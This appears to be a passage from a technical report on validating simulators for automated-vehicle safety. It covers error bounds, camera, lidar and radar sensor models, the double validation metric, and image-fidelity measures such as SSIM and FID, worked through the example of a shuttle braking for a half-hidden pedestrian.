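Here *s* is the standard deviation of 0.3 metres and *n* is the ten runs. The factor *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and is 1.83 for ten runs. It would be 1.64 if the true spread were known, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. Under the root, the 1 allows for the variation of the next stop, and 1/*n* for the uncertainty about the average. The result is

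*b* = 0.5 + 1.83 × 0.3 × 1.05 ≈ 1.1 metres.

A simulated stop therefore counts as a pass only if its clearance exceeds the limit by at least 1.1 metres. The limit is half a metre, so the simulated shuttle has to stop at least 1.6 metres short. The stop at 2.4 metres still passes, but the one at 0.9 metres, on which the developer based the original safety argument, no longer does.

More track runs would lower the bound only slightly, to about 1.0 metre with 30 runs and the same spread. With only three runs it rises to 1.5 metres, so the first few runs help most. To reduce it much further, the developer has to correct the simulator or make the shuttle's stops more consistent.

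The bound also covers only one further stop. To be 95% confident of covering 95% of all future stops, a developer needs a tolerance bound, which is about 1.4 metres for these ten runs. A claim about a rate as low as one collision in a million encounters requires other methods.

### Carrying the error to another scenario

The 1.1 metres can apply to a new scenario only if several things hold:

- The toolchain makes the same error there, or the developer knows how the error changes.
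- Real stops scatter no more widely than they did on the track.
- The ten stops were independent and typical. Ten stops in one afternoon share the same tyres, weather and brake temperature, so they may vary less than stops over a year.
- The clearances roughly follow a normal distribution, which the formula assumes.
- The driving software and the toolchain are the versions that the engineers compared.

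The first condition already fails at 40 km/h. If the simulated reaction is 0.06 seconds too fast, the error grows in proportion to speed, from 0.5 metres at 30 km/h to 0.67 metres at 40. If the simulated brakes are too strong, it grows with the square of speed, to 0.89 metres. The ten stops at 30 km/h fit both explanations equally well. If an engineer attributes the error to the camera model and delays the simulated reaction by 0.06 seconds, the simulator will match the average stop at 30 km/h. But if the simulated brakes caused the error, it will still overstate clearance by 0.22 metres at 40 km/h.

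Riedmaier and colleagues let the error vary with the scenario. They fit a simple linear model to the errors from their 17 test points:

*e* = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × speed + *w*₂ × sideways acceleration.

They then add a prediction interval with a half-width of

*t* × *s* × √(1 + **x**ᵀ(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**x**).

In this formula, *s* measures how far the fitted model is from the observed errors, **X** is a table of the tested conditions, and **x** describes the new scenario. The last term grows as the new scenario gets further from the tested ones, so the required margin is larger where there is less evidence. With ten stops in a single condition, the term equals 1/*n*, as in the braking example.

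The interval for overstated distances contained the errors at 16 of the 17 points, but this only mildly supports the method because the researchers had fitted the model to those same points. In *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles*, Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used true approval decisions as a stricter check and found that the method detected a systematic error in the simulator. Even so, a linear model cannot predict an abrupt change, such as when wet leaves rather than the brakes begin to limit the shuttle's deceleration.

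### Lane keeping on the road, emergency braking on the track

In the 2020 study, the simulator was too pessimistic. It mostly understated the distance to the lane marking by 0.1 to 0.3 metres, and it did not overstate it by more than 0.04 metres at any test point. The real car passed at 16 of the 17 points and the simulated car at only 10, so at least six of the seven simulated failures were false alarms. The researchers counted a point as passed if at least half of its runs passed, which is lenient for a safety test. They say a stricter rule would have revealed more failures of the real car.

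The researchers then drove the simulated car on the same two roads several times at arbitrary speeds and extracted 62 scenarios. The car passed 30 of them, and allowing for the model's error changed only one verdict, as one would expect from a simulator that hardly ever overstates safety. The method guards against overstating safety but does not correct false alarms, so a manufacturer with this simulator would have to improve it or face many unjustified failures. The researchers described their test environment as unfinished, and its developers used the results to correct it.

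Reisgys and colleagues, at Daimler Truck, tested production software for emergency braking. In one scenario, a truck approaches a stationary car at motorway speed. In another, it turns right in town, across the path of a pedestrian walking beside it. They simulated each scenario once, because the simulator's results barely varied, and compared that run with every track run. They also repeated the stationary-car simulation with a deliberate error in the measured distance to the car, to test whether their method would detect it.

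| Scenario | Pairs compared | Pairs with identical pass/fail results | Pairs judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Stationary car, with a sensor error in the simulation | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Right turn beside a pedestrian | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The sensor error made the simulated truck brake earlier but didn't change any verdict, so only comparing the movements revealed it. The mismatch in the right turn is more worrying because the simulated system braked for the pedestrian, while on one of the three track runs the real system did not and the driver had to step in. One simulated run per scenario cannot reproduce a failure that happens only some of the time.

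The thresholds for "equivalent" are a weakness of this method. Reisgys and colleagues derived them from the differences between the track runs, using a tolerance bound that becomes looser when there are fewer runs. The position threshold was about 2.4 metres for the stationary car, which had five runs, and 6.7 metres for the turn, which had three. A developer with less evidence can therefore find it easier to declare a match. The shuttle's tolerance of 0.4 metres is stricter and easier to defend, because it comes from the claim. Reisgys and colleagues call their comparison of single pairs "plausibilization", a preliminary step, and reserve "validation" for repeated runs in both environments.

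### Runs that do not repeat and simulators that disagree

Some simulators give different results when engineers repeat the same test. One common cause is that the connected programs exchange messages at slightly different times in each run, so the braking software may receive an image one update later than before. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this variation makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure, though it is not itself part of that gap. In the lane-keeping study, whose test bench included physical hardware, the simulated results varied about as much as the real ones. This similarity does not make the simulation more realistic, because the variation may have different causes on the bench and on the road.

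If a simulator can give different results for identical runs, passing a scenario once is weak evidence of safety. For example, if the shuttle hits the pedestrian in one out of ten runs of the same scenario, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time. The developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. The developer should therefore repeat a few scenarios with identical settings before comparing simulator results with track results. If the results vary and nobody can remove the cause, every scenario near the limit needs repeated runs.

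Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which the same driver-assistance system produced different results in different simulators, and the simulators also differed from reality. A developer who moves to another simulator therefore needs new matched pairs of simulated and physical tests, even if the scenarios and driving software stay the same. Some researchers combine the predictions of several simulators, but even when those predictions agree, they may not match what happens on the road.

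### How often verdicts transfer

Few studies have run the same scenarios in a simulator and with a physical vehicle and compared the outcomes. In an early example from 2020, described by Lambertenghi and colleagues, Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation, ran matching ones with a full-size car, and measured both collisions and the distance between the simulated and real paths. *SimVerity* names this kind of scenario-by-scenario track comparison as the closest precedent for its own comparison of verdicts. Driving software and simulators have changed a great deal since 2020, so the results are mainly of historical interest for a current toolchain.

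Several later experiments used small vehicles, which are cheaper and safer to crash. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared simulated and physical track tests of lane-keeping software that had learned to steer by copying a human driver. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four set-ups, from pure software to full physical tests, using a small vehicle with a camera and lidar. The 2026 mapping study cites evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to the physical platform. It also warns that a physical test on a small vehicle does not establish what a full-size one will do. For example, a model car weighing a few kilograms would be a poor guide to how a loaded shuttle brakes.

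The same mapping study shows how limited the published evidence is. Of its 235 studies, 132 compare simulation with reality directly or through matched tests. The researchers sort the measures into four families: sensor output, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use measures from two or more families, nine use three or more, and three, including one by Stadler and colleagues, use all four. Only eight studies report a pass/fail rate or a disengagement rate, which is how often the automated system hands over control or a human takes it.

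These counts don't show how often a measured discrepancy changes a verdict, which is the most important question. A flaw in the simulated image might make the shuttle detect the pedestrian later, and that delay might turn a pass into a collision. Each link needs its own evidence, because a study can measure images, braking and collisions without showing that one caused the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies establish these links. They suggest studying the whole chain in one experiment, with the same driving software, matching scenarios and the same pass/fail criteria in the simulator and the physical tests.

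The picture may be incomplete because the mapping covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018. Manufacturers may have much larger sets of unpublished matched runs. Among the published studies, 188 report no public code, data or other material that outsiders could use to check the results.

Some engineers nevertheless want driver-assistance features to be approved entirely in simulation. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) describes experiments intended to lead to this. An authority considering it would need a table for each feature showing where simulated and physical tests gave the same verdict and where they differed, with plenty of cases near the limit. The shuttle's developer needs the same kind of table for its own toolchain, because a rate measured with another vehicle, simulator and set of scenarios could be far too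 optimistic for a half-hidden pedestrian.

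## Validating models of cameras, lidar and radar

On the track, the real shuttle stopped on average half a metre closer to the dummy than the simulated one. The clearances alone could not show whether the sensors or the brakes caused the difference, so the developer has to test the sensor models separately. Each model computes its sensor's output from the shapes, materials, lighting and weather in the simulated scene.

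### Three kinds of sensor model

An ideal sensor model outputs a list of objects with their exact positions. It may leave out objects that are beyond the sensor's range or out of its view. It runs quickly and suits tests that assume perfect perception.

A statistical model starts from the same list and adds errors at the rates engineers measured with a real sensor. For example, it might drop the pedestrian from 20% of frames and shift her position by a few centimetres in the rest. The model doesn't represent what causes these errors, so engineers can't use rates from a dry day to predict errors on a wet one.

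A physics-based model traces light or radio waves from their source to the surfaces in the scene and back to the sensor, then simulates the sensor's processing. Its output is an image, a cloud of lidar points or a radar signal, so the shuttle's real detection software can run on it. In *Enhancing Radar Model Validation Methodology for Virtual Validation of Automated Driving Functions*, Elster (2025) considers such models potentially the most realistic, provided that the simulated surroundings are also valid. They need far more computing power, as well as material data for every surface.

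Many sensor models combine modelling approaches. Phenomenological models, for instance, use a simple formula to imitate the visible result of a physical effect. A draft ISO standard, 11010-2, classifies sensor models by their modelling approach and by the inputs and outputs they need, which should make products easier to compare.

### Sensor effects that matter for safety

A camera's automatic exposure adjusts to the average brightness of the scene, so on a sunny street it may leave the shadow beside a van almost black. A physics-based model multiplies the light reaching each pixel by the exposure time, adds noise and cuts off anything above the pixel's maximum. Noise matters most in the shadow, because a pixel that collects 100 photons varies by 10% from frame to frame, compared with about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000.

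Motion blur comes from movement during the exposure, and a model can reproduce it by averaging several images from that interval. A pedestrian walking across the camera's view at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 centimetres in a 20-millisecond exposure. At 12 metres, that is about three pixels for a camera with 20 pixels per degree. Lens flare occurs when a bright light reflects between the surfaces of the lens and veils part of the image. Engineers can model flare by tracing rays through the lens design, or by measuring the pattern one lamp produces and adding a scaled copy for every bright light in the scene.

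A lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses. The strength of an echo depends on reflectance, the share of light that a surface returns, and falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a surface with 80% reflectance at 100 metres can therefore detect dark clothing with 10% reflectance only up to about 35 metres away.

Dropout occurs when a lidar pulse brings back no usable echo. A simple model deletes points at random or whenever the computed echo is too weak. LiDARsim, presented in 2020 by researchers at Uber and the University of Toronto, was an early attempt to use real data to correct a physics-based simulation. It traced rays through streets reconstructed from recorded drives, then used a neural network to predict which rays would return nothing.

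Dropout matters more when few beams hit an object. Suppose a strip of the pedestrian 20 centimetres wide and 1.7 metres tall is visible beside the van, and the lidar's beams are 0.35 degrees apart horizontally and 0.9 degrees vertically. About 25 beams hit her at 12 metres, but only about six at 24 metres. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) uses this relation between point density and distance to check simulated lidars.

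Rain and fog weaken a lidar's echoes and add false ones from the droplets. A common model multiplies the echo's strength by e^(−2*αd*), where *d* is the distance and *α* describes how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, *α* is about 0.03 per metre. An echo from 12 metres away then keeps about half its strength, and one from 50 metres keeps about 5%.

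For radar, the received power is proportional to

*σV*²/*r*⁴,

where *r* is the distance and *σ* is the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects. The factor *V*² describes multipath, which occurs when waves reach the object and return by several routes, for example via the road surface, and strengthen or cancel one another. Some routes are so much longer that the radar reports a ghost target, an object where nothing exists. A physics-based model traces these routes, while a statistical one adds ghosts at a measured rate. Interference comes from other vehicles' radars, and models usually represent it as extra noise or false detections.

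### Choosing effects with a cause tree

No model includes every effect, so engineers need a way to choose. Linnhoff, Rosenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Serious Perception Sensor Simulation for Safety Validation of Automated Driving*, base the specification on a shared collection of cause-effect chains. The collection, PerCollECT, is a tree covering cameras, lidar and radar. It separates effects in the data from causes in the sensor's design and causes outside the sensor. One branch for the shuttle might look like this:

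- Effect: the lidar returns too few points from the pedestrian.
  - The echo is too weak.
    - Her clothing is dark and wet.
    - Water covers the lidar's window.
    - Rain or fog fills the air.
  - The van blocks most of the beams.
    - The developer mounted the lidar low on the shuttle (a design cause).

Experts then rank the branches by frequency and harm, using the scores described earlier for lidar. The tree contains no quantities, so engineers have to turn "too few points" into a requirement such as "within three points of the real count at 12 metres". They also have to specify which sensor output shows the effect. *Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* (2025) points out that engineers can't validate an effect that doesn't appear in the real sensor's accessible outputs. Its method adds one effect at a time where possible and repeats all earlier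 tests after each addition, because a new rain model could break a distance model that already worked.

### From raw signal to braking

Sensor data pass through several stages before the shuttle brakes, and engineers can compare simulation with reality at each one.

| Point of comparison | Example for the shuttle | What a good match can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Radar power reflected by the pedestrian | A small error that decides whether the signal crosses the detection threshold |
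| Detections | Share of frames in which the software detects her | Whether the misses come singly or in a row |
| Tracked objects | Time until the software confirms a moving pedestrian | Whether the braking software uses that track |
| Vehicle behaviour | Moment of braking and final clearance | Errors that cancel out |

Suppose a radar reports a detection when the signal is at least 10 decibels above the noise, meaning ten times its power. If the signal from a pedestrian is 11 decibels above the noise in simulation and 9 in reality, the 2-decibel error makes the radar detect the pedestrian in simulation but not on the street. For a lorry at 50 decibels, an error of 30 would not change whether the radar detects it.

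A simulated camera can also match the real one in detection rate but produce different results at the next stage, tracking. Suppose the camera supplies 20 frames a second, and the tracking software confirms a pedestrian after three detections in a row. Over one second, the simulated camera misses her in frames 5, 10, 15 and 20, while the real one misses her in the first four frames, when the van still hides half her body. Both detect her in 80% of frames. But the software confirms the simulated track in frame 3 and the real one in frame 7, 0.2 seconds later. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 1.7 metres in that time, over four times the developer's allowance.

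*A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021) evaluates a radar model on both its raw data and the results of a perception application that uses the data. *Providing Evidence for the Validity of the Virtual Verification of Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, de Graaff and colleagues, 2024) addresses the last stage of validation by comparing whole recordings of virtual tests with sufficiently similar real ones. It also proposes ways to extend one real recording to a set of virtual tests, which reduces the amount of real data required. But comparing behaviour rarely reveals which sensor effect caused a mismatch, so the earlier stages remain useful for finding faults.

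Some scores for raw data are hard to relate to safety. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) reports a statistical distance from real radar data of 35.8 when its simulation starts from lidar scans and 47.1 when it starts from camera images. The lidar version looks closer to reality because its distance is lower, but the score has no physical unit, so the shuttle's developer cannot convert it into metres of clearance.

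### The double validation metric

Philipp Rosenberger's double validation metric keeps the unit of the measured quantity and separates two kinds of error. It builds on the area metric from the track comparison. That metric can miss differences in scatter, because if every simulated value is larger than every real one, the area equals the difference between the two averages, however widely either set scatters.

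The double metric first calculates the bias:

*d*bias = ∫ [*F*real(*y*) − *F*sim(*y*)] d*y*.

This is the simulated average minus the real one. The metric then shifts the simulated curve by the bias and measures the area that remains, which is the scatter error:

*d*scatter = ∫ |*F*real(*y*) − *F*sim(*y* + *d*bias)| d*y*.

Suppose the real camera takes 0.40, 0.50 and 0.75 seconds to detect the pedestrian in three runs, and the simulated one takes 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. The bias is −0.05 seconds, so the simulated camera is too fast on average. Correcting for this changes the simulated times to 0.53, 0.55 and 0.57 seconds. They still differ from the real ones by 0.13, 0.05 and 0.18 seconds, and the average of these differences, 0.12 seconds, is the scatter error. In the slowest run, the corrected simulation detects the pedestrian 0.18 seconds too early, and the shuttle travels 1.5 metres in that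 time.

Elster tested the metric on a radar model with a metal corner reflector, which sends radar waves straight back. The reflector stood 29.56 metres from the sensor, and satellite positioning located both to within 2 centimetres. Elster compared five one-minute measurements with 15 simulations that varied uncertain inputs, such as the sensor's height. The simulated raw signal was more than 30 decibels too weak, or less than a thousandth of the real power. The scatter error was roughly 4 to 5 decibels in most of the simulations. Elster had calibrated the model to the reflector's radar cross-section at another position, which shows that a model can fit one output and still be badly wrong in another. The error reached 55 decibels at the same distance but a different angle, because the real radar registered a signal where the model contained only noise.

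In *Making Automotive Radar Sensor Validation Measurements Comparable*, Elster, Staab and Peters (2023) repeated a reflector measurement five times, and the average power changed by less than 0.2 decibels. But after they dismantled the equipment and rebuilt it the next day, the signal close to the sensor differed by up to 15 decibels. Rotating a parked Volvo XC90 typically lowered the signal from its position by 5.5 decibels. A developer who places a simulated vehicle at a slightly wrong angle could therefore blame the radar model for an error in the scene.

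The metric can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When engineers compare probability boxes instead of single curves, bias and scatter can both score zero if one box is much wider than the other, even though the curves inside the boxes differ. Elster and colleagues avoid this by comparing the individual curves in pairs.

The reference instruments need checking too. In an experiment that Elster describes, researchers joined two cars with a tow bar whose length they knew to within half a millimetre. At steady speed, the length measured by the cars' positioning systems fluctuated by about 2 centimetres. The researchers then replayed the drives in two commercial simulators. One simulator moved the cars off their recorded positions by more than the instruments' stated accuracy, so even a perfect sensor model would appear to have an error in it.

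### A lidar in a corridor

*Introducing a Development Method for Active Perception Sensor Simulations* reports a test of a physics-based lidar model in a 95-metre corridor at night. The researchers placed a flat, one-metre-square target with 80% reflectance at ten distances of up to 90 metres. A laser rangefinder, accurate to about 6 millimetres at the far end, supplied the reference distances. Three lidars of the same type each recorded 2,000 frames at every distance, and the researchers analysed only the central beam.

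The researchers first required the simulated lidar to differ from a real lidar by no more than two other real lidars did. The simulated noise met this limit at every distance, but most comparisons of measured distance failed. The researchers decided that two comparison sensors were too few to set a fair limit, so they used the manufacturer's stated accuracy of 3 centimetres instead. Every comparison then passed.

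The new limit is probably harmless for the shuttle, since 3 centimetres is less than a tenth of its allowance, but the researchers relaxed it after a failure and did not derive it from an intended use. They suggest taking the system under test into account in future. Another weakness is that they calibrated the model on the first half of one sensor's recordings and validated it on the second half, at the same distances. Three of them worked for the company that supplied the simulation software. The result supports the model's distance measurements for a bright, flat target indoors, but not for a target such as a pedestrian in a wet coat.

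### A radar and a hidden cyclist

A master's thesis with Volvo Cars, *Statistical Evaluation of Radar Simulation Models Towards Real Data* (Wikman and Nilsen, 2025), comes closer to the shuttle's problem. It uses recordings of Euro NCAP tests in which a car approaches a cyclist partly hidden by an obstruction. Wikman and Nilsen recreated the tests with a radar model that combines the ideal and statistical kinds, and applied the double validation metric to each measured quantity.

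When the car was travelling at 10 km/h, the distances to the cyclist had a bias of 1.6 metres and a scatter error of 1.0 metre. Some of this error may come from the reference positions, because the researchers had no exact record of where the car and cyclist were. The boxes they used to locate objects could be off by as much as half a car's length.

The number of detections is more worrying. At every speed Wikman and Nilsen tested, the simulated radar produced more detections than the real one until the last moment, when the numbers became similar. The real radar detected distant objects few times and near ones many times, while the model produced detections at a steady rate at any distance. A shuttle relying on this model could track a half-hidden pedestrian earlier in simulation than on the street, which would give false confidence in its safety. In a separate test with a car ahead, the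 model also gave the target a fixed radar cross-section, although the real value fluctuated widely. Wikman and Nilsen conclude that their method can reveal trends but may not be suitable for certification.

### Comparing camera models

Camera models can be tested the same way. *Evaluation of Perception Sensor Model Performance in Simulation based on Experimental Findings* recreates proving-ground drives in simulation, then compares camera, lidar and radar models with the real measurements. Some of the models use machine learning and others are commercial products.

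For the shuttle, engineers could film the dummy emerging from behind the van, recreate each run in simulation from its measured positions and lighting, and compare the brightness, noise and sharpness of the dummy's outline in the real and simulated images. They should also compare the frame in which the detector first finds the dummy. At 30 frames a second, an error of one frame changes the clearance by 0.28 metres, more than two thirds of the allowance.

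Visible differences alone are a poor guide to how a simulated image will affect a detector. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a real and a simulated image that differ in overall appearance, road markings, and the look of vehicles and other road users. A person may notice a wrong shade of asphalt that has no effect on the detector, but miss a slight lack of noise in the shadow that makes the detector faster.

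### The shuttle in the rain

Suppose the developer wants to extend the claim about the half-hidden pedestrian to rain in daylight. The shuttle uses all three sensors. The developer might decide as follows:

| Effect | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The van hides part of the pedestrian | Model for all three sensors | It largely determines when the software first detects her |
| Drops on the camera lens and lidar window | Model, using recordings from a wet shuttle | One drop can cover her for many frames in a row |
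| Underexposure beside the van | Model | Rain clouds reduce the light, and the van blocks more of it |
| Motion blur | Model by averaging images | Dull light requires longer exposures |
| Wet, dark clothing | Model with measured reflectance | It reduces the number of lidar points |
| Rain in the air between lidar and pedestrian | Replace with a fixed loss of echo strength | At *α* = 0.005 per metre, the loss over 12 metres is only 11% |
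| False radar and lidar echoes from rain | Model statistically | They may delay the confirmation of a track |
| Radar interference | Model as extra noise | Other vehicles on the street use radar |
| Lidar distance error of 3 centimetres | Leave out and deduct from the margin | The developer knows its size |
| Radar waves that reach her legs under the van | Leave out, after a track check | They could reveal her early, so omitting them should make the simulation more cautious |
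| Lens flare | Leave out | The claim excludes low sun and darkness |

The entry on radar waves under the van needs the most care. The extra path could also create a ghost target that confuses the tracking software, in which case leaving it out would make the simulation too optimistic. A few track runs with a real van would show whether this happens. Lens flare would have to be added back to the model if the shuttle started running at night, when headlights reflect off wet asphalt.

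Rain is difficult to reproduce. Elster and colleagues compared radar recordings of a parked car with and without natural rain. Rain raised the signal across the radar's view, especially near the sensor, and increased the number of detections. But they had no rain gauge, so their results can't be used to set the rainfall rate in a simulation. The shuttle's developer should record rainfall and drop size during every wet test.

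### Physical detail or a measured error

A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. The model Elster tested traced individual rays, but the number that happened to hit the reflector varied from moment to moment, which distorted the simulated signal. Each added effect also needs its own inputs, such as the reflectance of a wet coat, and guessing an input can cause a larger error than leaving the effect out.

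For the shuttle's narrow claim, a statistical model may be the better choice. Engineers could measure how long the sensors and software take to confirm the pedestrian on a wet track, and draw the simulated delay from those measurements. If they can show that the simulated delay is at most 0.03 seconds too short, the simulation overstates clearance by at most 0.25 metres, which is within the allowance. With a physics-based model whose error nobody has measured, the developer would not know how much clearance to deduct. However, the statistical model should reproduce whole sequences of detections and misses, because independent random misses would reintroduce the tracking error described above.

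Physical detail is useful because it can cover changes nobody has measured. If the developer retrains the pedestrian detector, the old delays no longer apply, but a physics-based model can supply images to the new detector immediately. It can also predict what happens when the camera is mounted 20 centimetres higher or a taller van parks at the kerb. These predictions still need spot checks, but the developer can use them to decide where to check.

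The developer could reasonably use both models. The physics-based model would be used to search for encounters in which the sensors detect the pedestrian late. The developer would then measure the delays in those encounters on a track and use them in the statistical model on which the pass/fail decision is based. This requires more track time after every change to the detector, but the safety case would then depend on a measured error.

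## Measuring the gap between synthetic and real images

The shuttle's developer can use a physics-based camera model to render thousands of pedestrians beside parked vans, then run the pedestrian detector on every image. This open-loop test gives a miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find. The miss rate is evidence about the street only if the detector makes much the same mistakes on synthetic images as on real ones. Engineers can compare the two kinds of image in several ways, but the measures that are easiest to compute are the least direct tests of whether the detector's mistakes match.

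| Measure | What engineers compare | Real images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Brightness, contrast and pattern of two images | Matched pairs |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | General visual statistics of two sets of images | Any comparable set |
| Feature distance | The network's internal response to two images | Matched pairs |
| Output difference | What the network detects in two images | Matched pairs |
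| Error rates | The share of mistakes on two sets of images | A labelled set from the same conditions |
| Safety-aware fidelity | Mistakes about the objects that matter for safety | Matched pairs |
| Decisive-feature fidelity | The parts of two images that determined the output | Matched pairs |

### How similar the images look

SSIM compares small windows at the same position in two images:

SSIM = (2*μ*ₛ*μ*ᵣ + *C*₁)(2*σ*ₛᵣ + *C*₂) / [(*μ*ₛ² + *μ*ᵣ² + *C*₁)(*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ᵣ² + *C*₂)].

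Here *μ* is the average brightness of the synthetic (s) or real (r) window, *σ*² is its variance, and *σ*ₛᵣ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The small constants prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

Small objects hardly affect that average. When the pedestrian is 12 metres away and the van hides all but a 20-centimetre strip of her, she covers about 19 by 160 pixels of the shuttle's 1,920 by 1,080 camera image, or 0.15% of it. A generator could leave her out and still score almost as well.

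FID compares two sets of images and needs no pairs. A network called Inception, which learned to classify everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers known as features. Engineers calculate the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix *Σ* of the features in each set:

FID = |*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₛ|² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ₛ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ₛ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, a paper on a simulator for aircraft approaches, point out that FID is biased for small sets, and that a low value does not show that each kind of scene looks right. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* adds that a single global score overlooks how many objects the images contain, how large they are and of what kinds. A synthetic set with too few half-hidden pedestrians could therefore still have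 an excellent FID.

FID can also improve far more than detector performance does. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reconstructed recorded drives in a digital twin of two South Korean districts, then used a generative network to make the renderings look like photographs. This cut FID by nearly 90%, from 101.3 to 12.7. They also ran three detectors trained on real images on the real and synthetic frames. The detectors reached 48% to 58% of their real-frame score on the plain renderings and 59% to 69% on the photographic versions, so 73% to 85% of the loss in detection remained. Some of that loss came from the reconstruction, because the corners of the simulated vehicles were on average 0.57 metres from those of the real ones.

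The same images were much better as training data. A detector trained only on them scored 90% as high as one trained on real images of the same scenes. Training images only have to teach the detector useful patterns, whereas test images have to make it fail where real ones would. A supplier's claim that its images train good detectors is therefore weak evidence that they are suitable for testing. Image scores are unreliable even for choosing training data. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) notes that FID often correlates weakly or inconsistently with a detector's accuracy, and in *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) the best single measure changed with the benchmark.

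Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, tested how well 13 existing measures of image quality predict the errors of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping network. The test images were simulated images made to look real by two types of generator network, each saved at three stages of its training. FID's correlation with prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping but only 0.24 for vehicle detection. SSIM was worse, because for one type of generator, higher SSIM scores went with slightly larger errors in vehicle detection.

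A measure tuned to each task did better. It checks only whether the object that matters, a vehicle or the road, is still in the right place in the generated image. Its correlations with prediction error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57, so at best it accounted for about a third of the variation. The study covered only two types of generator, and its lane-keeping images came from a model car on an indoor track. Still, the result suggests that the shuttle's developer should check the outline of the half-hidden pedestrian before the look of the whole street.

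### Internal features and outputs

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define fidelity at successive stages of a network. For a synthetic image *x*ₛ, a matching real image *x*ᵣ and a network *f*, feature fidelity requires

*D*(*f*ˡ(*x*ₛ), *f*ˡ(*x*ᵣ)) ≤ *ε*

at each chosen layer *l*. Here *D* is a measure of distance and *ε* is the tolerance. Output fidelity applies the same condition to the network's final output *f*(*x*).

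They also prove that similar pixels guarantee similar outputs only if the network is robust to changes of that size, and many networks are not. Feature distance compares the network's internal features instead of pixels, but it treats all features alike. The detector may respond differently to a simulated sky and still find the pedestrian, or a difference in a single feature may determine whether it finds the pedestrian at all.

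Engineers often measure the difference between a detector's outputs by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This measure can heavily penalize small shifts in boxes around narrow objects. If the detector draws a 19-pixel-wide box around the pedestrian in both images, but one box lies 5 pixels further to the side, the IoU is only 0.58. A shift of this size, about a quarter of a degree, would have little effect on the braking software, unlike a missing box.

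### Error rates that agree only on average

Engineers can compare miss rates without matching the images one by one, which makes this the most practical check for many teams. But an overall rate can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a fifth of the images in both sets show the street at night:

| | Share of images | Miss rate, real | Miss rate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20% | 12% | 6% |
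| Day | 80% | 3.25% | 4.75% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

- Real: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 3.25% = 2.4% + 2.6% = 5%.
- Synthetic: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 4.75% = 1.2% + 3.8% = 5%.

In a test with 10,000 pedestrians, the detector would miss 240 at night on real images but only 120 on synthetic ones. By day it would miss 260 on real images and 380 on synthetic ones. The synthetic set therefore understates misses at night and overstates them by day, although both totals are 500. If the operator later extends the service so that half of all encounters happen at night, the real miss rate rises to 7.6%, while the estimate from the synthetic set is only 5.4%.

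The remedy is to compare the rates separately for each condition that could affect the detector, such as darkness, rain, distance, clothing and how much of the pedestrian the van hides. The developer should choose these conditions before seeing the results, because with enough conditions the rates will differ in a few by chance.

Even when failure rates match within a group, the detector can be making different mistakes. It could miss 12 of 100 pedestrians at night in both sets, but miss people in dark coats in the real images and people under street lamps in the synthetic ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes this limitation of its own criterion, which requires the synthetic estimate of a failure rate to lie within a stated distance of the real one, with a stated confidence. With matched pairs, the developer can count how often the detector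 misses the same pedestrian in both images.

### Weighting mistakes by their effect on safety

Cheng and colleagues call a synthetic image safety-aware faithful if the network makes the same mistakes about safety-relevant objects in it as in its real counterpart. For a slow vehicle, a pedestrian 200 metres away is not safety-relevant, so the generator can render her poorly. But if the detector misses a pedestrian directly ahead in the real image, it must also miss her in the synthetic one.

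Cheng and colleagues compared 90 photographs from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, with three synthetic versions of each. They ran three detectors on the images and counted every nearby car that a detector found in one image of a pair but not in the other. Then they tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness to reduce the count. For one detector and one synthetic version, the count ranged from 244 mismatches at the worst setting to 215 at the best. The best settings for safety-relevant objects were not always the best for all objects. With another detector, slightly darkened images gave the fewest safety-relevant mismatches, while brightened ones gave the fewest overall. They tuned the settings and counted the mismatches on the same 90 pairs, so the improvement may not carry over to new images.

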